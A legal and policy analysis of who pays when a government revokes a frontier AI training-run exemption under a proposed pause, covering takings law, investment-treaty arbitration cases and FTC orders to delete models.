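The Court let parliament respond to a change in public attitudes after Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed nothing new about the dangers of German reactors. It reasoned that how much risk to accept from such a dangerous technology is partly a political question. It required a stronger justification for cutting the 2002 allowances, which were part of a deal meant to give the companies certainty. It also refused to hold long outages at the Krümmel plant against Vattenfall, because the company had no deadline under the 2002 law and therefore no reason to hurry.

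Unequal treatment strengthened the case for a remedy. E.ON and a fourth company, EnBW, had more than enough time to use their allowances. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) that parliament could have avoided the shortfall by staggering the closing dates differently, without delaying the end of nuclear power. The Court left parliament to choose between letting plants run longer, providing a workable way to sell the allowances, and paying compensation, which could be less than the allowances' full value.

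According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the law Parliament first passed as a remedy never took effect, because it depended on approval or a binding reply from the European Commission, which had sent only an informal letter. The law's conditions were also unreasonable, because the companies first had to try to sell their allowances to competitors without knowing what terms they would have to accept, and could end up with nothing.

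The parties signed a settlement on 25 March 2021, nearly ten years after the closures began. The Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021) reproduces the contract, which values the lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. The environment ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, lists payments for lost electricity of €1,425 million to Vattenfall and €860 million to RWE. For wasted investments, EnBW received €80 million, E.ON €42.5 million and RWE €20 million. In return, the companies dropped all their legal claims, including Vattenfall's separate arbitration. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, said in a press release quoted by Clean Energy Wire that the price was significantly lower than the companies' original demands.

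The Court distinguished between the twelve extra years granted in 2010 and the money the companies had spent because they expected those years. The companies received €142.5 million for the spending and nothing for the years themselves. Compensation for the whole extension at €33.22 per megawatt-hour would have come to about €60 billion, though this is a rough estimate because the rate reflects market conditions in 2021.

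### Takings law in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. Under the Federal Circuit's decision in *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004), a court first asks whether the claimant had a property interest and, if so, whether the government's action was a taking.

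If a regulation destroys all the property's economic value, the court does not ask what the owner had reasonably expected. In other cases it weighs three factors from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), in which the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above the station:

- the character of the government's action;
- its economic impact on the claimant;
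- how far it interfered with reasonable expectations on which the claimant had based its investment.

The station's owner lost. American Pelagic seemed to have a much stronger case under these factors. Government reports in the 1990s had described mackerel and herring off the Atlantic coast as plentiful and underfished, and a regional fishery council thought the United States needed larger vessels to compete. The company invested nearly $40 million in a 369-foot trawler, the Atlantic Star, and got its permits in 1997. Later that year, Congress cancelled them with a spending-law provision that affected no other vessel at the time.

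A lower court found that all three factors favoured the company and awarded it about $37.3 million. The Federal Circuit reversed at the first step, holding that the permits were not property, so it did not consider the three factors. The company had also argued that it had lost the use of its ship, which was property. But according to WILDLEX's *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States*, a database summary of the case, owning the ship did not include a right to fish, because Congress had already claimed sovereign rights over the fish when the company bought the vessel in 1996. In 2023, in a case brought by Fishermen's Finest, the Federal Circuit again described fishing permits as revocable privileges.

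A laboratory that bought its chips after a pause began would be in much the same position as American Pelagic. One that bought them earlier could argue that owning them had included a right to train large models. That would be a complaint about the pause itself, though. Rising rental prices for H100s also suggest that the chips would keep much of their value.

A promise from the government can change the result. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of test data that it had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. The Court accepted that trade secrets could be property, and then divided the data by date:

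| When Monsanto submitted the data | The government's position at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | An explicit promise for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The law said in advance how the EPA could use and disclose data | No |

Training code and weights could probably qualify as trade secrets too. If an exemption promised that inspectors would keep them confidential, and the government then gave them to a competitor, the laboratory might have a claim even though the exemption itself was not property. The justices also said that Monsanto could seek compensation after the disclosure but could not block it. A laboratory with a similar claim over a revocation would probably have to stop training and sue later.

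### A Swedish restaurant's licence

The European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions", which European judges read more broadly than American judges read "property" in the permit cases. In Tre Traktörer v. Sweden (1989), Swedish authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol after finding discrepancies in its accounts, and the restaurant closed. The European Court of Human Rights held that the business interests that depended on the licence were possessions.

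The restaurant still lost this part of its case. The judges treated the withdrawal as a control on the use of property and accepted that it struck a fair balance, given Sweden's wide discretion over alcohol policy. They did find a breach of the right to a fair hearing, because the owners could not challenge the withdrawal in court. A European laboratory could therefore succeed at the step where American Pelagic failed and still receive nothing for its lost business.

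### The indemnity for banned pesticides

A legislature can also choose to pay compensation that the constitution doesn't require. In 1972 the US Congress gave the EPA stronger powers over pesticides. Section 15 of the amended law required the agency to compensate people who owned stocks of a pesticide when the agency suspended and then cancelled its registration. Supporters thought it unfair for people who had bought a lawful product to bear the whole cost of a sudden ban. The payments also made the new powers easier for farmers and manufacturers to accept.

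Section 15 bases payment on what the stock cost, up to its market value, so it doesn't cover lost future sales. It also excludes anyone who knew of facts that made the pesticide unfit for registration and kept producing it without telling the EPA promptly.

After the EPA suspended the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986, the scheme left it with large bills for unused stock. Critics objected that taxpayers were insuring chemical companies against the dangers of their own products, and that the cost discouraged the agency from acting. In 1988 Congress barred payments under the general scheme unless it had set aside money for them in advance. It kept a separate entitlement for farmers and other end users, who had less influence over a product's safety.

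### A run revoked at 60%

The earlier run on 50,000 rented chips would cost $104 million in rent over 29 days. If the authority revoked the exemption at 60%, the company would have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent about $63 million. The authority might revoke it because it can prove that the company hid extra computation at a second cloud provider. Or it might do so because research elsewhere has shown that the training method is too dangerous, even though the company has done nothing wrong.

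| Approach | Hidden computation | New research |
|---|---|---|
| American takings law | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless the government had made an explicit promise or took the model itself |
| German constitutional law | Probably nothing | Possibly part of the company's spending |
| European Convention | Probably nothing, as in Tre Traktörer | Possible, if the company bears an excessive share of the cost |
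| A law modelled on section 15 in its 1972 form | Nothing, if it excluded companies that hid breaches | The cost of what the company had bought, without lost profits |

The outcome is hardest to predict in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court gives weight to how far owners are responsible for the reasons behind their loss, which helps the innocent company. But an exemption that a government grants as a favour looks more like the 2010 extension than the 2002 allowances, so the company would probably get no compensation for the unused 40% of its compute budget. Its best claim would be for money it spent after receiving the exemption and before the first official warning. If the authority had suspended the run earlier, any spending after the suspension would be at the company's own risk.

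The company would also still have the unfinished model. If it could lawfully earn $20 million from the model, its loss on the rent so far would be about $43 million. It might also owe $42 million for the rest of the rental period, but in a tight market it could probably find another user for the chips.

### Whether governments should pay

Some useful runs would not happen without compensation. A company might refuse to spend $100 million on a safety experiment if it could lose the money halfway through because of somebody else's research. This argument is weaker for ordinary commercial runs, because a pause is supposed to discourage those.

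Compensation could also improve cooperation, since a laboratory that expects to lose everything has a reason to hide an alarming test result. Another argument for compensation is fairness. In Penn Central, the Supreme Court said that compensation stops the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that everyone should share.

The objections to compensation are its cost and moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else pays for the consequences. A company that could recover all its spending would have less reason to choose a safe training method or to stop early. An authority short of money might also let a worrying run continue to avoid paying compensation, and the amount owed would be largest near the end of the run, when the model is most capable.

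For these reasons, full compensation seems a mistake, but paying nothing when an exemption is revoked through no fault of the company also seems unwise. Paying part of the company's documented costs would leave it with a reason to be careful and reduce what it loses by reporting a problem. The case for paying is much weaker when an exemption expires, renewal is refused or the company is proven to be at fault.

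### Terms that change the answer

Negotiators can settle much of this in advance:

- **Revocability:** The exemption could state that the authority may revoke it on listed grounds, including new evidence, and that it creates no property right. The company could then hardly claim to have expected anything else. Investors would want a higher return for the risk.
- **Renewal:** The exemption could say that it carries no promise of renewal. Officials would have to be equally careful, because parliament's encouragement was what created the German claims for wasted investments.
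- **Changes to the limits:** If the authority might later add an end date to a compute budget, the exemption should say so from the start. Otherwise the holder could make Vattenfall's argument that it had no reason to hurry.
- **A bond:** The company could deposit money before training, get it back if it complied and lose it for proven fault. The authority would not have to sue to collect it. Forfeited money should go to a fund that the authority doesn't control, so that it gains nothing by finding fault. A large bond would keep out smaller laboratories.
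- **A payment schedule:** A formula could replace years of argument over what a half-trained model is worth.

One possible formula is

**payment = share × (documented costs − value the company keeps)**

The share might be zero if the company was at fault and one half if new evidence led to the revocation. In the example, the innocent company would receive about $21 million. The formula should exclude lost profits, which are speculative for an unfinished model. A company that reported the problem itself could receive a larger share.

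A levy on all exemption holders could pay for this compensation. If the authority revoked one exemption in ten through no fault of the holder, and every run was the size of this one, each holder would owe about $2.1 million, or 2% of the rent. The levy would also keep the cost off national budgets. If American taxpayers had to compensate American laboratories, the US government would have one more reason to veto a revocation under the MIRI draft.

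## Claims under investment treaties

Even if an exemption states that it creates no property right, a government that revokes it may still owe money under an investment treaty. In such a treaty, two or more states promise to protect investments by each other's companies and citizens. The Legal 500's *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses* (2026) explains that many treaties also let investors take a government directly to arbitration, which is called investor-state arbitration. The treaties are binding law, but the cases below concern landfills, pesticides, satellites and oil, so those cases apply to AI training only by analogy.

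### Who can sue whom

Only a foreign investor can bring a claim under an investment treaty. An American laboratory therefore can't use one to sue the United States for revoking its exemption, but the laboratory's foreign shareholders can often claim for the lost value of their shares.

A company's nationality can affect which legal claims it can bring, even in disputes over the same equipment. Several European governments have forced telephone networks to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The Danish operator TDC NET could rely only on Danish law, and a Copenhagen court ordered the state to pay it about $12 million for removing the equipment, as Xu reports in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (2026). Huawei, as a foreign investor, has brought a treaty claim against Sweden.

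The defendant in an investment treaty claim is a state. An international authority like the one in the MIRI draft would not be a party to any investment treaty. If it revoked an exemption for a training run in Sweden, the Swedish government would have to enforce the order, and the investor would sue Sweden. Sweden might then have to choose between breaching the pause and paying damages.

Each side usually appoints one arbitrator to the tribunal, and a third presides. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Tribunals almost always award money and very rarely order a state to restore a permit, so a treaty claim would make a revocation expensive but probably wouldn't restart the training run. Tribunals don't have to follow each other's decisions, which makes results hard to predict.

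### Two claims and two defences

In an indirect expropriation, the investor keeps legal ownership of its investment, but the state's actions destroy most of its value. Tribunals usually require a "substantial deprivation", and a fall in profits doesn't meet that standard.

Most treaties also promise "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals have found breaches where officials acted arbitrarily or secretively, or defeated an investor's legitimate expectations. An expectation is strongest if the government gave the investor a specific assurance and the investor relied on it when investing.

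States usually defend against expropriation claims by invoking their police powers. A state generally owes no compensation for regulation that it adopts in good faith, without discrimination, to protect the public. This defence doesn't automatically defeat a claim of unfair treatment, because a state can treat an investor unfairly even when its regulation has a good purpose.

Some treaties also have an essential-security exception. Some versions cover measures "necessary" for security, which lets arbitrators decide what was necessary, while others cover whatever the state itself "considers necessary". The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes further by requiring the tribunal to find that the exception applies if either government invokes it in an investor's case.

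### Eight cases

| Case | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tecmed v. Mexico | Refused to renew a landfill's permit | Mexico had to pay $5.5 million plus interest |
| Chemtura v. Canada | Cancelled registrations for a pesticide | The company lost |
| Methanex v. United States | California banned a petrol additive | The company lost its $970 million claim |
| Devas v. India | Ended a lease of satellite capacity | India had to pay $111 million plus interest |
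| Deutsche Telekom v. India | Ended the same lease | India had to pay $93 million plus interest |
| Huawei v. Sweden | Excluded Huawei from 5G networks | No public award by early December 2026 |
| Rockhopper v. Italy | Refused an offshore oil concession | €190 million plus interest, until a committee annulled the award |
| Vattenfall v. Germany | Set closing dates for nuclear plants | Settlement |

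#### Refusing renewal and cancelling permission

Tecmed, a Spanish company, bought a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo, Mexico, in 1996. The landfill's permit had to be renewed every year. In 1998 Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew it and ordered the landfill to close. According to IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico*, a case summary by a think tank on sustainable development, the company had broken some rules by storing waste meant for another facility and accepting liquid and infectious waste without a permit. Tecmed had also agreed to move the landfill farther from the city but hadn't done so.

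The tribunal nevertheless found an expropriation. It thought the breaches were minor, saw no evidence of a serious threat to public health and concluded that the refusal mainly reflected local political opposition. It decided that the burden on the company was disproportionate to the aim, using a test borrowed from European human rights law. It also found that the agency had treated the company unfairly by failing to make its intentions clear.

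Tecmed is relevant to AI exemptions because the permit in that case had expired. The tribunal held that the company could expect to recover its investment over many years, even though each permit lasted only one year. A laboratory that trained a series of models under routinely renewed exemptions could make the same argument. An exemption for a single training run with a planned end exposes the state to less risk of such a claim.

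In Chemtura, an American company sued under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) after Canada cancelled its registrations for products containing lindane, a pesticide that the Stockholm Convention later listed. UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada*, an entry in a United Nations database, puts the claim at $100 million, while *NAFTA Chapter 11 Investor-State Disputes* (2014) gives $83 million.

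The tribunal rejected Chemtura's expropriation claim because the loss wasn't substantial. The investment was the company's whole Canadian subsidiary, and lindane products were only a small part of its business. The tribunal also found that Canada had validly used its police powers by acting without discrimination to protect health and the environment, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. It declined to second-guess the regulator's science. Chemtura had to reimburse Canada for about $3 million in costs, according to the Council of Canadians' *Panel dismisses Chemtura's NAFTA challenge*.

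A large AI developer that loses one exemption looks more like Chemtura than Tecmed, because it can keep selling its other models. But a holder that put each training run in a separate subsidiary could argue that the revocation had destroyed the whole investment. An authority could prevent this argument by granting exemptions only to the main operating company.

Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient in a petrol additive that California banned after finding it in drinking water. The tribunal dismissed the company's claim in 2005. It said that a non-discriminatory regulation adopted for a public purpose and with due process is not an expropriation unless the government has given the investor specific commitments that it won't regulate in that way. California had given none, and Methanex knew that American regulators often restricted chemicals for health reasons.

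This reasoning helps a state that adopts a pause more than one that revokes an exemption. A pause applies to everyone, and most developers have no promise that governments won't adopt one. An exemption names its holder, compute budget and end date, so it looks much more like a specific commitment. Listing the grounds for revocation in the exemption would weaken a claim based on it.

#### Security as a defence

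In 2005 the Indian company Devas leased satellite capacity from Antrix, a company owned by the Indian government. The government had Antrix annul the lease in 2011, citing the needs of the armed forces and other public services. Two groups of Devas's foreign shareholders brought claims under different treaties.

The tribunals disagreed about the security defence. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a 2026 law firm note, reports that the Devas tribunal attributed 60% of the annulment to essential security and reduced the damages accordingly. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected the defence altogether. Treaty wording may explain part of the difference, since the Devas treaty covered action "directed to" protecting security, while the Deutsche Telekom treaty required the action to be "necessary". India has resisted paying. In 2021 its National Company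 Law Tribunal, a domestic body for company cases, ordered the liquidation of Devas for fraud, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2022.

A split like the one in Devas could easily arise over an AI exemption. A government might revoke a foreign laboratory's exemption partly because its model had failed a test and partly to help a domestic competitor. Records of the failed test, and independent confirmation of the result, would then greatly help the state defend the claim.

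Huawei's case against Sweden may show how a tribunal treats a technology ban based on security. Sweden barred bidders for 5G licences from using Huawei equipment in their 5G networks and made them remove it from older networks by 2025. According to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, Huawei is claiming 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million, for indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and treatment worse than that of Swedish companies. The tribunal held its hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024 (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 8*, 2024). A company whose training run was stopped could wait two years for a ruling, but its claim for money wouldn't depend on the run still being possible.

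#### Phasing out oil and nuclear power

Rockhopper, a British oil company, wanted to develop a field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy's parliament banned new projects close to the shore, and the country refused the company a production concession. In 2022 a tribunal held that the company had already earned a right to the concession and that the refusal was an unlawful expropriation.

A review committee annulled the whole award on 2 June 2025 because it found that the tribunal had not been properly constituted. One arbitrator had not disclosed his conviction by an Italian court decades earlier or his later acquittal, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The company has resubmitted its claim to a new tribunal (IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*). The annulled award has no legal force, but its reasoning still shows how arbitrators could make a state pay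 heavily for a late change of policy. The first tribunal never decided whether Italy had treated the company unfairly, according to Cambridge International Law Journal's *The Rockhopper Annulment*, so the new tribunal could rule on that question and reach a different result.

Vattenfall, a Swedish company, claimed €4.7 billion from Germany over the nuclear phase-out but dropped the claim in the 2021 settlement, which paid it €1.425 billion. No tribunal ruled on whether Germany had breached the treaty. RWE, a German company with no treaty claim, settled at the same price per unit of lost electricity, so Vattenfall got no visible premium from arbitration. The threat of an award may still have raised the price for both companies.

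### From money spent to profits lost

When a state breaches an investment treaty, arbitrators usually try to put the investor in the financial position it would have been in without the breach, a principle that goes back to a 1928 international court judgment. For an expropriation, they often award the investment's market value just before the state acted.

They can estimate that value from what the investor spent, from sales of similar businesses or from future income. The last method is called discounted cash flow. It adds up the income expected each year, reducing later years because that money is less certain and arrives later:

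**value = income in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + income in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …**

Here r is the discount rate, which is higher for risky projects.

Suppose the company whose exemption was revoked 60% of the way through its training run had foreign owners with a treaty claim. It had spent $63 million on chip rent and would have needed another $42 million to finish. It keeps an unfinished model worth $20 million. Its lawyers say the finished model would have earned $400 million a year after running costs for three years, and they use a discount rate of 20%. The income figures are invented.

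| Basis of the claim | Calculation, in millions | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $63 − $20 | $43 million |
| Expected profits | $843 − $42 − $20 | $781 million |
| Expected profits, with a one-in-four chance that the model succeeds | $211 − $42 − $20 | $149 million |

The claim for profits is 18 times the claim for money spent, and 37 times the $21 million due under the compensation formula in the previous section. Its size also depends heavily on a guess about success. The state's lawyers would point to failed runs, falling prices and how quickly newer models replace old ones.

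Tribunals are often sceptical of such forecasts. Tecmed asked for about $52 million based on projected income, but the landfill had operated under its ownership for only about two years. The tribunal instead took the purchase price of roughly $4 million and added later investment and a limited allowance for earnings. In December 2025 another tribunal rejected a €22.7 million claim over Ukraine's electricity tariffs. It found no breach and also considered the losses too hypothetical, according to the Ukrainian justice ministry's account in Ekonomichna Pravda's *Арбітраж у Стокгольмі прийняв рішення щодо "зеленого тарифу" в Україні*.

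The Rockhopper tribunal, by contrast, counted future income from an oil field that had never gone into commercial production. An AI developer could argue that its forecast was better than an oil company's because its earlier models had years of sales. That might persuade a tribunal if the new model was a routine upgrade, but past sales would be weak support for a forecast of income from a first medical model or a safety experiment.

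A pause also makes the exempted model more valuable, because the holder can charge more and keep its customers longer if nobody else may train a competitor. A holder that claimed lost profits would therefore be asking the state to pay for a scarcity that the state's own ban had created. Arbitrators should probably exclude the profits due to that scarcity from their forecast, but they might not.

Large awards are less common than the famous cases suggest. *Revista Română de Arbitraj, Volume 20, Issue 1* (2026) reports that 60% of the disputes that tribunals decided in 2025 ended with no damages, while 18% brought the investor more than $50 million. These figures cover every kind of investment, so they are a poor guide to the odds in a dispute over AI.

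### Which investors could sue over a training run

The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. They began negotiating one in 2008 and never finished. That removes the most obvious source of claims under a pause that the two countries lead. Other countries have treaties that could matter:

| Home of the investor | Location of the run | Route to treaty arbitration |
|---|---|---|
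| United States | China | None |
| China | United States | None |
| United States | Britain, India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | None |
| United States | Canada | None for new claims since 2023 |
| United States | South Korea | Their trade agreement |
| Singapore | United States | Their trade agreement |
| Japan, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | United States | None |
| Britain | United Arab Emirates | A treaty from 1992 |
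| China | Britain, Canada, the United Arab Emirates or most of the EU | Treaties of varying scope |

Most American laboratories therefore have little direct protection in the countries where they are most likely to build. Among their investors, Singapore's sovereign fund GIC owns part of Anthropic and could perhaps sue the United States under a treaty if an exemption were revoked. Its chances would be poor, because the treaty's security exception leaves the American government largely free to judge what its security requires. Gulf and Japanese funds have also invested heavily in American AI, but they have no comparable treaty.

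China is more exposed than the first two rows suggest. Gáspár-Szilágyi's *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost* counts 26 EU states with Chinese investment treaties, which protect investors from both sides. A European shareholder in a Chinese laboratory could sue China, although many older Chinese treaties let arbitrators decide only how much compensation an expropriation requires. In January 2025 a tribunal ordered China to pay $26 million, and China appealed (HFW, *Forum shopping, illegality and state resistance*). Another tribunal rejected a German investor's €90 million claim over demolished buildings (Law360, *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China*, 2026).

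EU law bars investors in one member state from using arbitration against another under the Energy Charter Treaty, the agreement behind the Rockhopper and Vattenfall cases. Courts outside the EU may disagree. In January 2026 a Singapore court upheld a £183 million award against Poland despite the objection that EU law barred the arbitration, according to Mondaq's *Singapore court upholds intra-EU ECT arbitration award, dismisses objections based on Komstroy*.

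The White & Case note suggests that technology disputes are becoming more common. It lists threatened claims by the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia against the Netherlands, by the camera maker Hikvision against Canada, and by American investors in the retailer Coupang against South Korea. The note advises foreign AI companies to check their treaty protection, and says tribunals are likely to consider each AI rule's purpose and effect and the words of the treaty. It covers data rules, biased output, chip exports and military use, but not limits on training. Its example of expropriation is similar to such a limit, because it includes measures that destroy an AI investment's value without seizing it.

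### Borrowing a treaty and outliving one

A company whose home country lacks a useful treaty can sometimes hold its investment through a company in a country that has one. The claimants in Devas were companies registered in Mauritius and backed by American investors. The United States had no investment treaty with India, but Mauritius did. An American laboratory could similarly own its Emirati data centre through a British subsidiary.

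A company can restructure too late to gain treaty protection. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then sued under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In 2015 a tribunal refused to hear the case because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. A developer would therefore have to restructure before a dispute over a pause became foreseeable, and the public debate in 2026 may already have made one foreseeable. Some treaties also deny protection to companies with no real business in their supposed home country.

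An investor may also be able to borrow terms from another treaty, because many treaties require a state to treat investors no worse than it treats those from third countries (most-favoured-nation treatment). In June 2026 Sweden's Supreme Court considered a claim against Georgia by a man with British and Georgian nationality. The treaty between Britain and Georgia sent disputes only to ICSID, which doesn't accept individuals' claims against their own country. The court let him use the wider choice of forums in Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg. It relied on the wording of the most-favoured-nation clause in the British treaty, so the ruling wouldn't apply to every treaty.

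A state can't quickly avoid claims by leaving its investment treaties, because many have a sunset clause that protects existing investments for ten to twenty years afterwards. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016, and Rockhopper brought its claim in 2017 under a twenty-year clause. If a state left a similar treaty in 2027 to join a pause, investors already in the country could bring claims until 2047. A state can cancel a sunset clause if the investor's government agrees, and many EU states did this in 2020 for treaties among themselves.

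### Carve-outs, waivers and priority for the pause

States could amend their investment treaties so that arbitrators can't hear claims about the pause. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement offers a precedent, since it lets its members block investors' claims against tobacco controls. Amending the treaties would be difficult because there are thousands of them. States could sign one agreement that changes all the treaties among them, but their treaties with states outside that agreement would stay the same. The amendment should also bar investors from using a most-favoured-nation clause to get around it.

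An authority could act sooner by requiring the holder, as a condition of the exemption, to sign a waiver before training began. The holder would promise not to bring treaty claims over expiry, refusal of renewal or revocation on the listed grounds. Tribunals have disagreed about whether an investor can give up treaty rights in advance, since two states created those rights, and an unclear waiver would probably fail. A laboratory's signature also might not bind its foreign shareholders. The authority could require large shareholders to sign too, and make the holder reimburse the state if anyone else sued. Getting those signatures would be manageable for a private company with a few dozen major investors, but much harder for a listed company whose shares change hands every day.

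A third option is a clause in the pause agreement giving it priority over investment treaties. NAFTA gave certain environmental agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, priority over its own obligations, but required governments to choose the available measure that conflicted least with NAFTA. A priority clause binds only the states that accept it. If Sweden joined the pause and the investor's home country didn't, Sweden would still owe that investor the protections in the older treaty. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so a pause agreement between only those two would have none to override between them.

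All three remedies would also protect a government that used the pause as a pretext to cripple a foreign competitor. Negotiators could limit that risk by blocking treaty claims only where an independent panel, like the one in the earlier timetable for suspensions, had upheld the revocation. A state that refused to show the panel its evidence would remain open to a claim. If the panel upheld a revocation without finding fault, the payment formula in the exemption could replace treaty damages.

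## Destroying the model weights

A company still has the model after arbitration, whether it wins or loses, so an authority that ends an exemption could also order the holder to destroy the weights. The MIRI draft has no rule on this. But American regulators have made companies delete much smaller models, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have watched governments destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents.

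### What the holder would have to destroy

A trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. That fits on one drive small enough for a pocket, and a 10-gigabit network connection can copy it in about 27 minutes. The finished weights are also only one of several things that a holder would have to find. The sizes below are rough estimates for a model with a trillion parameters:

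| Item | Size | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 TB | Run the model |
| Compressed weights, at half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | Run a slightly weaker version |
| One snapshot with its optimiser state | 14 TB | Resume the training run |
| Backups, and copies on the machines that serve customers | At least 2 TB each | Run the model |
| A fine-tuned version | 2 TB, or a few gigabytes if the developer saved only the changes | Run a specialised model; the changes alone are useless without the original |
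| A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the first model's outputs | 0.2 TB | Get some of the original's ability at lower cost |
| A trillion tokens of synthetic data | About 4 TB | Train other models |

The compressed version would fit on a fingernail-sized memory card. The snapshot is larger because common training methods store several high-precision numbers for each weight, totaling about 14 bytes. A run that saves a snapshot every 33 minutes for 29 days writes about 1,250 of them, or more than 17 petabytes. Developers usually delete most snapshots during the run, so a useful inventory has to record deletions as well as existing files.

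The limits of the list are less obvious. If the holder spent a month using the model to write training data for a smaller one, destroying only the first model would leave much of its ability in the second. But an order covering everything the model had influenced would apply even to a customer who had used it to tidy a few lines of a dataset. A workable rule might cover every altered version of the original weights, plus any model that the holder trained mainly on the original's outputs. No order can destroy every copy of published data or openly released weights, because strangers have already downloaded them.

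### American orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, first used this remedy in 2019. It ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it "in whole or in part", according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so the order was a poor test of whether companies comply.

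Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, justified it on the grounds that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it (quoted in a note by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

Everalbum ran a photo storage app, Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company had switched on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly with its users' biometric information. After each deletion, the company had to send a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material if a court or another law required it to, but had to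 describe the material and explain why it was keeping it, then delete it within 30 days of the requirement ending.

The order would bind Everalbum for twenty years. The FTC could demand records on ten days' notice, interview any employee who agreed to talk, and send staff posing as customers.

In March 2022, the FTC settled with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected information about children under 13 without properly telling their parents or getting consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the main terms. The companies had to pay $1.5 million and, within 90 days, delete any models built even partly with the children's information, with a sworn statement again serving as proof.

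The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in its shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned it from doing so for five years and gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every third party that had received the material, apart from government bodies, tell each one to delete it and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward the replies to the FTC. The deletion clause imposed duties on Rite Aid and people acting with it, so a recipient that ignored the letter would not itself have broken the clause.

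None of these deletion clauses requires an inspector to witness the deletion. The FTC relies on the company's oath and on its own power to investigate later. That may be enough for a diet app, since few managers would risk a perjury charge to keep a model of modest value. But a frontier model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company or give a state a military advantage, and an oath is weak protection against either of them secretly keeping a copy.

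The deadlines are also far too long for a training pause. If an authority revoked a 60-day exemption on day 18 and allowed 90 days for deletion, the model could still exist until day 108, and a thief could copy it at any time before then.

### The FTC's retreat since 2025

The FTC has used the remedy less under President Trump. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant. That order had banned a service that could help people write fake reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) does not describe it as a deletion order, but the reversal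 shows how easily a later government can undo such terms.

In March 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) points out that recent settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion.

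The OkCupid case nevertheless ended with a deletion. In 2014 the site had given photos and demographic data to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company whose investors included OkCupid executives. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

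Clarifai had held the photos for about twelve years. Deleting a model takes away future profits but not those a company has already made, so an authority that wanted to remove the whole benefit of a breach would also have to impose a fine.

### European law on models trained with unlawful data

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase the data it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate.

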